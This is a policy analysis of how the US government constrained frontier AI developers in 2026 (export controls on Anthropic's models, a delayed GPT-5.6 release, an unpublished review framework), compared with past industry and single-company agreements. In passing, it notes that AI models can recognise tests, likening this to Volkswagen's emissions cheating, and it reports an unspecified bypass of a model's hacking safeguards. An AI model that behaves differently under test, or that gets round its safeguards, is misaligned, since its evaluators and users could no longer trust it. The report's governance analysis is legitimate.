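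The Pentagon may have treated two similar suppliers differently, or their contracts may differ in ways that OpenAI's summary doesn't show. For example, a clause that forbids only surveillance that is already illegal would be compatible with "all lawful uses" and add no further restriction. It also matters who decides whether a particular use is allowed when the two sides disagree. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly agreed "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract. Outsiders would need the full text of both contracts to settle the question.

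### Executive Order 14409

Anthropic's relations with the rest of the government continued after the quarrel. On 7 April, the company announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and offered it to selected organisations for defensive work. Officials and Amodei discussed collaboration later that month, and Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun using the model. The Center for American Progress traces the executive order of 2 June to the Mythos announcement.

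Much of the order concerns the defence of government networks, and the White House presented it that way in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3, on frontier models, gave agencies 60 days to set up the classified hacking tests that the NSA's director uses to decide which models are covered, and to design the voluntary procedure for giving the government up to 30 days' access to those models. The developer and the government together choose the "trusted partners" that receive a covered model next.

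The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and the order sets no limit on the time between that release and the public one, so a developer that takes part could delay its public launch by much more than a month. The order does require the government to protect the developer's intellectual property and confidential information. Its tests cover only hacking, so the procedure would not apply to a model that could help somebody make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking.

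Both sides of the later argument rely on section 3(c), under which nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the clause limits only section 3, and section 5(a) preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws. The Center for American Progress calls the export controls that followed a stark contradiction of the order. They did contradict its tone, but the Commerce Department used a separate statute that the order did not change.

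Some critics objected before any controls were in place. On 8 June, Heath (2026) argued in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order rested on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

### The June export controls

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Fable 5 and its more tightly restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The letter barred foreign nationals anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model without a licence from his department. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which republished a Bloomberg report. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, cites reports that the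 company had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Since Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, it cut everyone off that evening.

Officials had apparently learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, reportedly found by researchers at Amazon, that could release hacking abilities Anthropic had meant to block. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. If they were right, the government restricted one company for something its competitors' products could also do. But officials may have worried about what else a determined attacker could get out of a stronger model, and they have not published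 the evidence that would show whether this fear was reasonable.

#### The legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two powers. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown, a law firm, thought the models' reported abilities gave the concern about military intelligence a factual basis, but found the use of these powers novel in several ways.

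If the letter covered the models themselves, it was unprecedented, although the department had extended its controls to model weights in January 2025, in a rule that the Trump administration chose not to enforce. The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export, whereas the department's advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on its website, took the opposite view of remote access to software. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. The letter also used a rule about particular countries to restrict foreigners from every country. A developer that had read the published guidance on 11 June would have concluded that it needed no licence to sell access to a customer in Canada.

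The government says it had run out of alternatives. According to the Atlantic Council, a senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A few hours is very little time to negotiate over a product with hundreds of millions of users, though waiting even that long is risky if attackers are about to exploit it. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding and said it had received only verbal evidence. Both accounts could be true, since officials could have pressed the company hard without explaining exactly what worried them.

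#### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, the more restricted model, citing "significant progress" on the risks, as Fortune (2026) reported. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on that model. Fable 5, the version for the general public, was offline for 19 days, until 1 July, the day after the department withdrew the controls.

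*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick accepted Anthropic's commitments on security, future models and malicious activity in return for lifting the controls. He warned that he could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. Under the second condition, Anthropic could keep every commitment and still lose access to its foreign customers.

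The two sides negotiated these terms in private. The Atlantic Council points out that the department often explains export restrictions in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but didn't in this case. Another developer in the same position wouldn't know whether it had to make similar promises, or whether they would be enough.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to open its new model, GPT-5.6, to everyone on 26 June. Instead it gave access to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. It said the government had requested this, and described the arrangement as a short-term step while officials worked out a repeatable process. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "bad news" on social media and said the process was not "optimal". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for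 a broad launch.

Anthropic had lost two models two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had an obvious reason to agree. That doesn't mean the administration threatened OpenAI. Showing a powerful model to trusted partners first is a sensible precaution, and the June order recommended something similar. OpenAI also needed the government's goodwill for other reasons, including its Pentagon contracts.

The agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, but the administration declined to publish it. Several senators wrote to ask for details, according to the Center for American Progress. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) reports that by mid-October outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether participating developers could share their models with foreign governments. A developer outside the framework may therefore not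 know whether it should be part of it.

### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues that the government now operates a de facto licensing system. In his view, it arose from a combination of steps. The administration sets a secret standard, helps decide who gets a model early, and has shown what can happen to a company that doesn't cooperate. He says experts across the political spectrum share this view. His main worry is that a president could abuse the system, for example by giving his own party early access to a model before an election and denying it to the other, or by approving a model from a company in which his family had invested. Conner presents these as possibilities and has no evidence that either has happened.

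Anthropic was briefly subject to literal licensing in June, when it needed a licence to serve any foreign customer. The evidence of a wider licensing system is weaker. The best example is the delay of GPT-5.6, because OpenAI gave up a launch date without a formal order and released the model after the administration approved. But this happened before the framework existed, in the two weeks when Anthropic's models were still restricted or had only just returned. If a developer released a covered model without asking the government and suffered no consequences, that would count strongly against Conner's claim, but outsiders would struggle to recognise such a case because they don't know which models are covered.

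The administration can reply that its framework is voluntary, and that it had to act quickly on evidence it couldn't disclose. The need for some power of this kind isn't really in dispute. In its statement objecting to the June order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, according to Sobhan. If he is even roughly right, it would be strange to leave releases entirely to the companies. But this is also a reason for a proper licensing system. A developer that applies for an ordinary licence usually knows the criteria, gets a decision with reasons and can appeal. OpenAI seems to have had none of these protections while it waited for approval.

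### The episodes against the five tests

| | Pentagon designation | June export controls | GPT-5.6 release | August framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public rules | Partly: the contract clause and the statutes | Statute only, with no criteria for AI models | None | None |
| Rules set in advance | Yes, but officials stretched them | Contrary to published guidance | No | Yes, for companies that have seen it |
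| Like cases treated alike | Doubtful, given OpenAI's contract | Disputed | Unclear | Unknown |
| Decider with no stake | No | Doubtful | Unclear who decided | Doubtful |
| Right to challenge | Yes, in court | In principle | Nothing formal to challenge | None under the order itself |

The Pentagon's designation did better than the others on publicity and the right to challenge, but it clearly failed the test that the decision-maker have no stake in the outcome. Hegseth was the customer in a contract dispute, and he also decided whether the supplier was a danger to national security.

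The NSA has a milder version of this conflict under the August framework. Its director decides which models are covered, and so which models the government may see early. The agency also reportedly uses Mythos and has a professional interest in software that can hack. This gives the director a reason to set the threshold for coverage low. A developer might not mind much, as long as the threshold was equally low for its competitors.

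The government ordered one company to shut foreigners out of Fable 5 but only asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. The two cases are difficult to compare because Fable 5 was already in public use when officials heard about the weakness, while GPT-5.6 had not been released, so a request for a delay was enough. GPT-5.5 is a fairer comparison, since it was on sale in June and, according to Anthropic, could do the same things. Officials have not explained publicly why they did not restrict it.

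The right to challenge a decision is less useful when the decision takes effect immediately. Anthropic won a preliminary injunction against the Pentagon on 26 March, 17 days after it sued, which is fast for a court. At that speed, an injunction against the June order would have come at about the time the controls ended anyway. Negotiating was probably the sensible choice for Anthropic, but it meant no judge ruled on whether the department had the power it claimed.

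### What the public record can't settle

The evidence about motive is much better for February than for June. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", Hegseth complained of its "arrogance", and the lawsuit revealed the emails and the memo behind the designation. Lin could therefore compare officials' public statements with their private actions. The appeals court in Washington considered the same dispute and still found enough support for the designation, so there is no agreement even with a fairly full record.

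The only sources for June are a letter that gives no reasons, an anonymous quotation and Anthropic's own account. The earlier quarrel makes retaliation plausible, but the Commerce Department withdrew the controls within three weeks, and the government also asked OpenAI to hold back a model.

The administration was also divided over Anthropic. Commerce had an agreement to test the company's models while the Pentagon was trying to get rid of them. In September, a day after Lutnick commented on the company, Michael publicly insisted that it was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. Lutnick's reasons for acting in June may therefore have differed from Hegseth's.

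Classified evidence might show that the weakness in Fable was far worse than Anthropic believed, or that officials overreacted to a routine finding. It is also unknown what officials would have done if OpenAI had refused to delay GPT-5.6, which matters a lot for whether OpenAI consented voluntarily.

A lawsuit could have answered some of this. Mayer Brown reported that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in June to overturn the export controls, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. To defend itself, the department might have had to produce the record behind its decision, as the Pentagon did. But courts seldom rule on orders that no longer apply, so withdrawing the controls may also have spared the department from having to explain them.

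## How have agreements with whole industries worked?

A government can avoid some of the problems of bargaining with one company at a time by agreeing the same terms with a whole industry. Governments made such agreements for decades before frontier AI, mostly to reduce pollution. A 2003 review by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy*, concluded that companies had met most of their agreed targets, but that few agreements had improved the environment much beyond what would have happened without them. Morgenstern and Pizer's *Reality Check* (2007), a collection of case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan, was slightly more positive, reporting typical gains of around 5%.

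An industry can therefore keep its promise and achieve very little if it promises only what it was already going to do. European carmakers missed an ambitious target but still made progress.

### The European carmakers' promise

In 1995 the average new European car emitted about 185 grams of CO2 per kilometre. EU leaders wanted 120 g/km by 2005, or by 2010 at the latest, according to *EU Climate Policy for Passenger Cars*, a briefing by the campaign group Transport & Environment. In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) promised 140 g/km by 2008, and Japanese and Korean carmakers promised the same by 2009. Governments hoped to cover the remaining 20 grams with better consumer information and taxes that favoured efficient cars, according to a proposal published by the Council of the European Union.

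The promise was much more precise than most AI pledges. The European Commission welcomed its "clearly quantified" objective, which relied on the test EU law already prescribed for new cars. ACEA had an interim target of 165 to 170 g/km for 2003, and the Commission and member states monitored progress together. The Commission could propose a law if the carmakers fell short.

ACEA's members met the interim target, partly by selling more diesel cars, which use less fuel. DieselNet's *EU* describes the agreements as an important reason for Europe's shift to diesel. Diesel engines also emitted more nitrogen oxides and soot, so some of the progress worsened air quality. After 2001, average CO2 emissions barely fell. The average new car sold in the EU in 2008 emitted about 154 g/km, according to the European Environment Agency, so the industry had delivered roughly two-thirds of the promised cut.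 An EU source quoted in Just Auto's *Cars won't make 08 CO2 goal* had still expected European carmakers to miss the target only narrowly, at 145 to 148 g/km.

ACEA had promised an average for the whole association, with no targets for individual companies. A carmaker that wanted to sell heavier, more powerful cars could leave the cuts to its competitors, which is the free-riding that Dawson and Segerson's model predicts. The reason for this design was legal. CORDIS's *ACEA commitment in compliance with competition rules* reports that the Commission found no conflict with EU competition rules, largely because each carmaker remained free to choose its own emissions level and compete on technology. That freedom also made the agreement hard to enforce. AI developers who wanted to slow down together could face the same dilemma, since a limit for each company is easier to enforce than a shared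 aspiration but looks more like a restraint of trade.

The threatened law did come, but slowly. The Commission proposed it in December 2007, the EU adopted it in April 2009, and its first binding targets applied in 2012, 14 years after ACEA's promise. The regulation set an overall target of 130 g/km and gave each manufacturer its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars. Since 2019 a manufacturer that exceeds its target has had to pay €95 per car for each g/km of excess, so one that sells a million cars and misses by 3 g/km owes €285 million. By 2015 the official average had fallen to about 120 g/km.

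Emissions on the road fell much less. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that the gap between official tests and real driving grew from under 10% in 2001 to about 40% in 2015, as carmakers learned to exploit the test. On these figures, official emissions fell by about 30%, but real emissions fell by only about 10%. AI developers could exploit a fixed capability test in the same way. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic has warned of this for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Volkswagen programmed some diesel cars to recognise an official test and emit less nitrogen oxide during it. AI models can sometimes recognise tests too, without being programmed to.

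### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Its main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, which all members had to adopt. Nash observes that trade associations' environmental codes emerge in industries that the public considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. The public increasingly sees frontier AI this way.

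Responsible Care contained more than 100 management practices, on subjects ranging from emergency planning to waste. But companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress once a year. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. The association could expel members, but it had not expelled any for poor performance by 2000, when King and Lenox published the best-known test of the programme, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

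King and Lenox used the toxic-release reports that US factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, three years before the programme started and seven years after. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

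Companies that polluted heavily for their sector were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. This is a demanding test, because only companies that joined or left during the period can show an effect. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not helped its members improve faster. Economists who later matched members' plants with similar plants elsewhere, using data up to 2001, estimated that membership raised toxic pollution by about 16%.

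The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while other companies improved faster. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. Membership also made it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones, so careless members faced less pressure. The White House accord of September 2026 could have a similar effect, since all six signatories will soon be able to point to an internal team and an outside auditor.

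The study helped to change the programme, according to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, which cites a federal government report. In 2002 an industry representative told the student newspaper Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*) that the association had replaced its codes with a single management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. The association later required outside certification of the management system as well. This made it harder for a company to adopt the programme only on paper. But a certifier checks whether a company has a working system for managing pollution, and a plant with such a system can still pollute a lot. Audits of whether an AI developer's controls are "operating as intended" have the same limitation.

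Outsiders would find it difficult to repeat King and Lenox's work for AI. King and Lenox could judge the programme because the law required every large plant to publish its emissions, whether or not it took part. AI developers publish no comparable figures on near misses or attempted misuse, and six companies would be too few for a statistical comparison even if they did.

### The nuclear operators' institute

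Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every company with a licence to build or run a commercial US reactor belongs to it, and it now has 22 members. INPO describes its work in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published in 2026. INPO spends about $110 million a year, mostly from members' dues, and borrows about a third of its technical staff from the industry for 18 to 24 months at a time.

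INPO's teams visit each plant about every two years. A full review involves 18 to 25 experts, including people from other plants, who inspect maintenance, engineering and training, and watch operators handle simulated emergencies. The team gives the plant a score from 1 to 5, and INPO tells the company's chief executive the result in person. INPO monitors data between visits and pays more attention to weak plants. If a company doesn't respond, INPO can take the matter to its board of directors and, as a last resort, suspend its membership.

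A bad score also costs money, because the industry's mutual insurer receives INPO's reports and the results affect premiums. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside INPO. He attributes INPO's strength to the Price-Anderson Act, which makes operators share the cost of an accident. If the damage exceeds the plant's own insurance, every operator has to contribute, currently up to about $158 million per reactor, so a careless company is a financial risk to all the others.

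The NRC backs INPO with its power to shut a plant down. If a company doesn't report a violation of federal rules, INPO must ensure that the NRC learns of it. King and Lenox note that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that one of these cases ended in a shutdown order. They hypothesise that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", meaning people who understand the work but don't belong to the industry.

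US reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980, while INPO reports that the median plant is now able to produce more than 93%. Radiation doses to workers and industrial accidents are close to record lows, and no US commercial reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island. It is difficult to say how much of this is due to INPO, because every operator belongs to it and there are no non-members to compare them with. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's lobby group, NEI, also credits the NRC, the operators' own safety culture and better use of risk analysis. Peer inspection has missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, which neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed in time.

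INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, arguing that staff would otherwise be less frank. Retire Nine Mile One, a citizens' coalition in New York, complained to a senator that the public couldn't see the findings even though the NRC was relying on INPO for some of its monitoring. The secrecy is more tolerable because the NRC does its own inspections and publishes most of the results. If an AI institute kept its reports confidential and there were no such regulator, the public would have to place a lot of trust in the institute.

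The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is probably the most attractive model for frontier AI, because it involves a small number of companies that one bad accident could ruin. But most utilities were local monopolies when they founded it, so they could lend each other inspectors without losing customers. An engineer from Google who spent a week inspecting OpenAI would see valuable secrets. Nuclear operators had also run reactors for two decades and knew a lot about running a plant well, while AI developers are still working out what good practice is.

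### Drug user fees

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 puts many of the duties on the state. Drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which promises in return to review their applications by set deadlines. For a new type of drug, it aims to act on 90% of standard applications within ten months of accepting them for review, and on 90% of priority applications within six. The FDA can meet a deadline by refusing approval, so paying the fees does not guarantee a favourable decision.

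The FDA and the drug industry renegotiate the terms every five years. Congress has the final say and must pass a new law before the current programme expires in September 2027, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The fee for an application with clinical data was $4.3 million in the 2025 financial year, according to RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees*. Fees covered 77% of the cost of drug reviews that year, or $1.36 billion, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress*. The FDA pools the money instead of charging for each review, and it may collect fees only if public funding stays above a minimum that rises with inflation.

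The FDA mostly meets its commitments. Its *Performance Report to Congress* shows that it met all ten of its review goals for applications received in the 2024 financial year, and 25 of 32 procedural goals, such as holding meetings on time. The median time to approve a standard new drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Both sides have strong reasons to continue, because companies can't sell a new drug without approval and the FDA would lose most of its review budget if the programme lapsed.

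The deadlines may have made reviews worse in some cases. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were several times more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers corrected some errors but stood by their conclusion. A deadline for testing AI models could create the same pressure to rush, particularly if the tester could not ask for more time.

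Negotiations also give the regulated companies unusual access to their regulator. The log in FDA's *PDUFA VIII* lists more than 50 meetings with industry between early November 2025 and early January 2026, but only three with patient groups and other outsiders. In May 2026 the FDA held a half-hour online meeting to tell patient and consumer groups that the negotiations were over (FDA 2026). The public has no such log of Anthropic's talks with the Commerce Department.

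The proposed terms for 2028 to 2032 would also serve industrial policy. Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026) describes a 50% discount on application fees for companies that run at least one early trial in the United States, and a small-business waiver limited to American companies. Two companies with equally safe drugs could therefore pay different fees because of where they tested them. A government could add similar favours to an agreement with AI developers, although the FDA had to publish its proposals for comment and must now submit them to Congress.

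A fee agreement could help both AI developers and the government. Developers would know how long a review would take, unlike OpenAI when it was waiting for approval of GPT-5.6, and the government could afford more testers. But only a handful of developers would fund an AI tester, compared with the hundreds of drug companies that pay the FDA, so any one developer could threaten the tester's budget unless the fees were compulsory. The drug agreement also depends on a statute that already requires approval and on clinical trials, an established way of testing drugs. Ten months would be far too long for an AI review, because a developer might have replaced the model by then.

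### What separated success from failure

| | Measurable target | Outside checking | Law in reserve | Shared exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmakers | Yes, but only for the group | Yes | Yes, but slow | Weak | Missed, with partial progress |
| Responsible Care before certification | No | No | Not tied to the programme | Reputation only | No faster progress than non-members |
| INPO | Scores and plant data | Yes, by peers | Yes, a regulator that can shut plants | Reputation and money | Large improvement with several causes |
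| Drug user fees | Yes, deadlines | Yes, reports to Congress | Yes, the fees expire | Little | Deadlines mostly met |

The carmakers had a numerical target and an outside check, but these weren't enough because no company was accountable for the shortfall. This is the easiest problem to solve for AI, because there are so few developers that an agreement could name each one and specify its obligations.

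Choosing the right number is harder because researchers haven't agreed on how to measure how dangerous a model is, as the dispute over perplexity showed. Governments can still set measurable duties, such as reporting an incident within a fixed number of hours or giving testers access by a certain date. These duties are worth having, but Responsible Care shows how little a company's procedures may reveal about the harm it causes. An AI agreement would need to allow revision far more often than every five years, without letting the companies weaken it each time.

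The threat of a law gives companies a reason to keep their promises, as the bargaining model predicts, but only if breaking those promises makes the law more likely and the law can take effect in time. The export controls of June 2026 came far faster than the EU's law on cars, but they were a poor incentive because Anthropic could keep its commitments and still face new controls. INPO's members, by contrast, know that the NRC is more likely to intervene if a plant is badly run.

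AI developers share a reputation, and a disaster at one company could bring strict laws for all. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) warns that companies in this position may still free-ride. The Price-Anderson Act reduces this problem in nuclear power because each operator could have to pay a large sum for its rivals' accidents.

Legislators could create a similar pool for AI, but setting the contributions would be difficult. Insurers know the location and design of every reactor, whereas a copied AI model could cause harm anywhere. Anthropic has also warned that a catastrophe might cost more than the whole insurance industry could pay. The nuclear pool also comes with a cap on the industry's total liability, which leaves the public exposed to the largest accidents.

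## How have agreements with single companies been checked and enforced?

Many of the commitments US officials obtained from AI developers in 2026 bind only one company each. Governments have made similar agreements with banks, foreign-owned companies, Facebook and Boeing, and the World Health Organization (WHO) has made them with vaccine makers. An authority can tailor such an agreement to the company, but somebody has to check whether the company complies, and the authority has to act if it doesn't.

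### Examiners inside banks

Government examiners work on the largest US banks all year round, often in the banks' offices. At national banks, the examiners come from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury. They read internal reports, question managers and score the bank from 1 to 5 on matters such as capital and management. The OCC pays them from compulsory fees that it charges every bank it supervises, based mainly on the bank's size, so a bank can't stop paying an examiner it dislikes. Senior examiners who leave must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised.

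When examiners find a problem, they first record it as a matter the bank must fix. If that isn't enough, the regulator can ask the board to sign a memorandum of understanding, which lists corrections and deadlines. The memorandum is confidential, and breaking it brings no automatic penalty. The next step is a formal agreement, which the regulator normally publishes and can back with fines for every day of a breach. The step after that is a cease-and-desist order, which a federal court can enforce. Banks usually consent to these orders, but a bank that objects gets a hearing and can then appeal to a court. In the worst cases the authorities can close the bank.

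Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that this system is strong because the bank does not control the supervisor's pay, everyone knows which step comes next, and the supervisor has real power at the top. They argue that the evaluators now starting work inside AI companies have none of these three advantages.

US officials had no such series of escalating steps in June 2026, when they went from a few hours of private talks with Anthropic to an order that led the company to disconnect every user. A signed agreement with dates would have been a natural step in between, if there was time for one.

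Even a severe sanction can let a company keep operating. After Wells Fargo's staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank in February 2018 from growing beyond about $1.95 trillion in assets until it improved its controls. Existing customers kept their accounts, and the restriction cost the bank more the longer it took to comply. The Federal Reserve lifted it in June 2025. An AI regulator could similarly bar a developer from training a more capable model until it fixed its security, while letting it keep selling its existing models.

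A ladder can also encourage supervisors to move too slowly. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Its supervisors had started work on a memorandum of understanding the year before but had not issued it. Supervisors of AI developers may have less time to act, because an AI agent can break into another company's servers in an afternoon, while a bank's problems usually build up over months.

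The comparison with AI also fails because a bank needs a charter and deposit insurance, which the state can withdraw, while a US AI developer needs no licence to operate. Bank supervisors can also measure capital against a legal minimum, but AI evaluators have no comparable number to check.

### Agreements with foreign-owned companies

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign purchases of US businesses for national security risks. If it finds one, it can negotiate a national security agreement with the companies or ask the president to block the deal. A typical agreement restricts access to sensitive data and requires the company to appoint a government-approved security officer or director and to report incidents.

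Many agreements also require an outside monitor. The company pays the monitor, but the government approves the choice and receives the reports. A 2018 law requires CFIUS to ensure that the monitor owes no fiduciary duty (a legal duty to put another party's interests first) to the company.

T-Mobile signed an agreement in 2018 to get approval for its merger with Sprint. According to CFIUS, between August 2020 and June 2021 the company failed to prevent unauthorised access to certain sensitive data and was slow to report some of the incidents. CFIUS first gave notice of a penalty in 2023 and announced the final amount, $60 million, in August 2024. Export Compliance Daily's *CFIUS Publishes Enforcement Details, Including $60M Fine of T-Mobile* (2024) noted that this was the first time CFIUS had named a company it penalised. The penalty equalled less than seven hours of T-Mobile's 2023 revenue,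 which was about $79 billion.

CFIUS dates from 1975, but its public list contains only two penalties from before 2023. According to the Treasury, as reported by the law firm Willkie (2024), CFIUS issued three times more penalties in 2023 and 2024 than in its whole previous history. The increase seems more likely to reflect lax checking before 2023 than better behavior by companies in that period, since the Treasury also says it has added enforcement staff.

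In another case on the list, a company's majority shareholders arranged the removal of all its independent directors, which left the security director's post vacant and the board's security committee unable to function. CFIUS treated this as a breach, and the company paid a penalty of $8.5 million. The White House accord of September 2026 also relies on a board committee, but it doesn't prevent anyone from removing the committee's members.

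For minor first offences, CFIUS can send a letter recording the violation, which may count against the company later. For serious ones, it can seek an injunction or reopen its review of the whole deal. In a 2024 case, the foreign buyer agreed to give up its stake in a subsidiary and pay an $18 million penalty. CFIUS could waive part of the penalty if the companies finished the work. An AI agreement could use the same incentive to get a security problem fixed quickly.

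Companies have limited rights to challenge CFIUS. Courts won't review the president's judgement that a deal threatens national security. But in 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington held that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that had bought wind farm projects, was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. Anthropic said that in June it had received only verbal evidence, so even this right would have improved its position.

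#### TikTok

CFIUS began investigating TikTok in 2019 because its Chinese owner, ByteDance, had bought Musical.ly, a Shanghai-based video app with many American users. By August 2022, TikTok had drafted a detailed agreement under which a separate US subsidiary, with directors subject to government approval, would control Americans' data. The software company Oracle would store the data and inspect TikTok's source code, and the government could order a temporary shutdown if TikTok broke certain terms. TikTok said it had spent more than $2 billion on these arrangements.

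The government rejected the draft, largely because it didn't believe it could verify compliance. In court it said that TikTok's source code ran to about two billion lines and that Oracle would need three years to review it. By then TikTok would have changed much of it. An AI evaluator has a harder problem in one respect, since nobody can yet read a model's intentions from its weights. But an evaluator can test the model's behaviour, and can check many of a developer's duties, such as limiting who may copy the weights, without understanding the model.

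In April 2024, Congress passed a law that named ByteDance and set a deadline for it to sell TikTok or face a ban. The Supreme Court upheld the law against a constitutional challenge in January 2025, but President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement while his administration arranged a deal. The deal closed in January 2026 and left ByteDance with just under 20% of a new US company. Enforcement still depended on the president's preferences, even after the Court had upheld the law.

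CFIUS has the most leverage before it approves a merger. Afterwards, its threat to reverse the merger is less credible because doing so would be expensive for everyone. A government negotiating with an AI developer could regain its leverage with every new model if it had legal power over releases.

### Facebook's assessors

In 2012 the FTC settled charges that Facebook had deceived its users about privacy. Under a 20-year order, the company had to run a privacy programme and hire an independent professional to assess it every two years. Facebook chose and paid the assessor, the accounting firm PwC. The company had to send the first report to the FTC, but later ones only if the agency asked.

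PwC concluded in its report for February 2015 to February 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. But in December 2015 Facebook had learned that an app developer had passed users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The company admitted in 2018 that the data came from up to 87 million people. PwC had largely tested whether Facebook was operating the controls that its managers described. The White House accord calls for a similar kind of audit.

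In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year, for violating the order. The FTC's commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two. The dissenters objected that it released Facebook's executives from liability for earlier violations of the order and did little to change how the company made money. Investors had expected a penalty of about that size, and the share price rose when the figure leaked.

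Under the settlement, the FTC must now approve the assessor, who has to gather evidence independently instead of relying mainly on what managers say. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, has to certify compliance every quarter and risks personal penalties for false certification. In 2023 the FTC reported that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, and it accused the company of breaking the new order too. The company disputed this.

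Facebook paid both assessors, so the changes in who approved them and how they worked may have mattered more than who paid them. This is only one comparison, and any assessor would have looked harder after Cambridge Analytica. Still, if the FTC's current inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI ends in orders, the 2019 terms would be a much better starting point than the 2012 terms.

The FTC could impose such a large penalty only because Facebook was already under an order, and the penalty came seven years after that order. An AI developer could release many generations of models in that time.

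### Boeing's inspectors and its prosecution agreement

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf because it has too few engineers to do it all itself. Boeing pays these employees, and the FAA supervises them. According to the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, this arrangement did not ensure that the employees were independent enough.

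The arrangement covered the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The watchdog found in 2021 that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of this software until after the first crash.

Two of Boeing's technical pilots had also deceived the FAA group that decided how much training airline pilots needed. The Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) mentions that other Boeing staff had told different FAA officials about the software's wider role. One part of the agency therefore had information that another lacked. The same could easily happen in a US government that tests AI models in one agency, measures their hacking ability in another and receives incident reports in a third.

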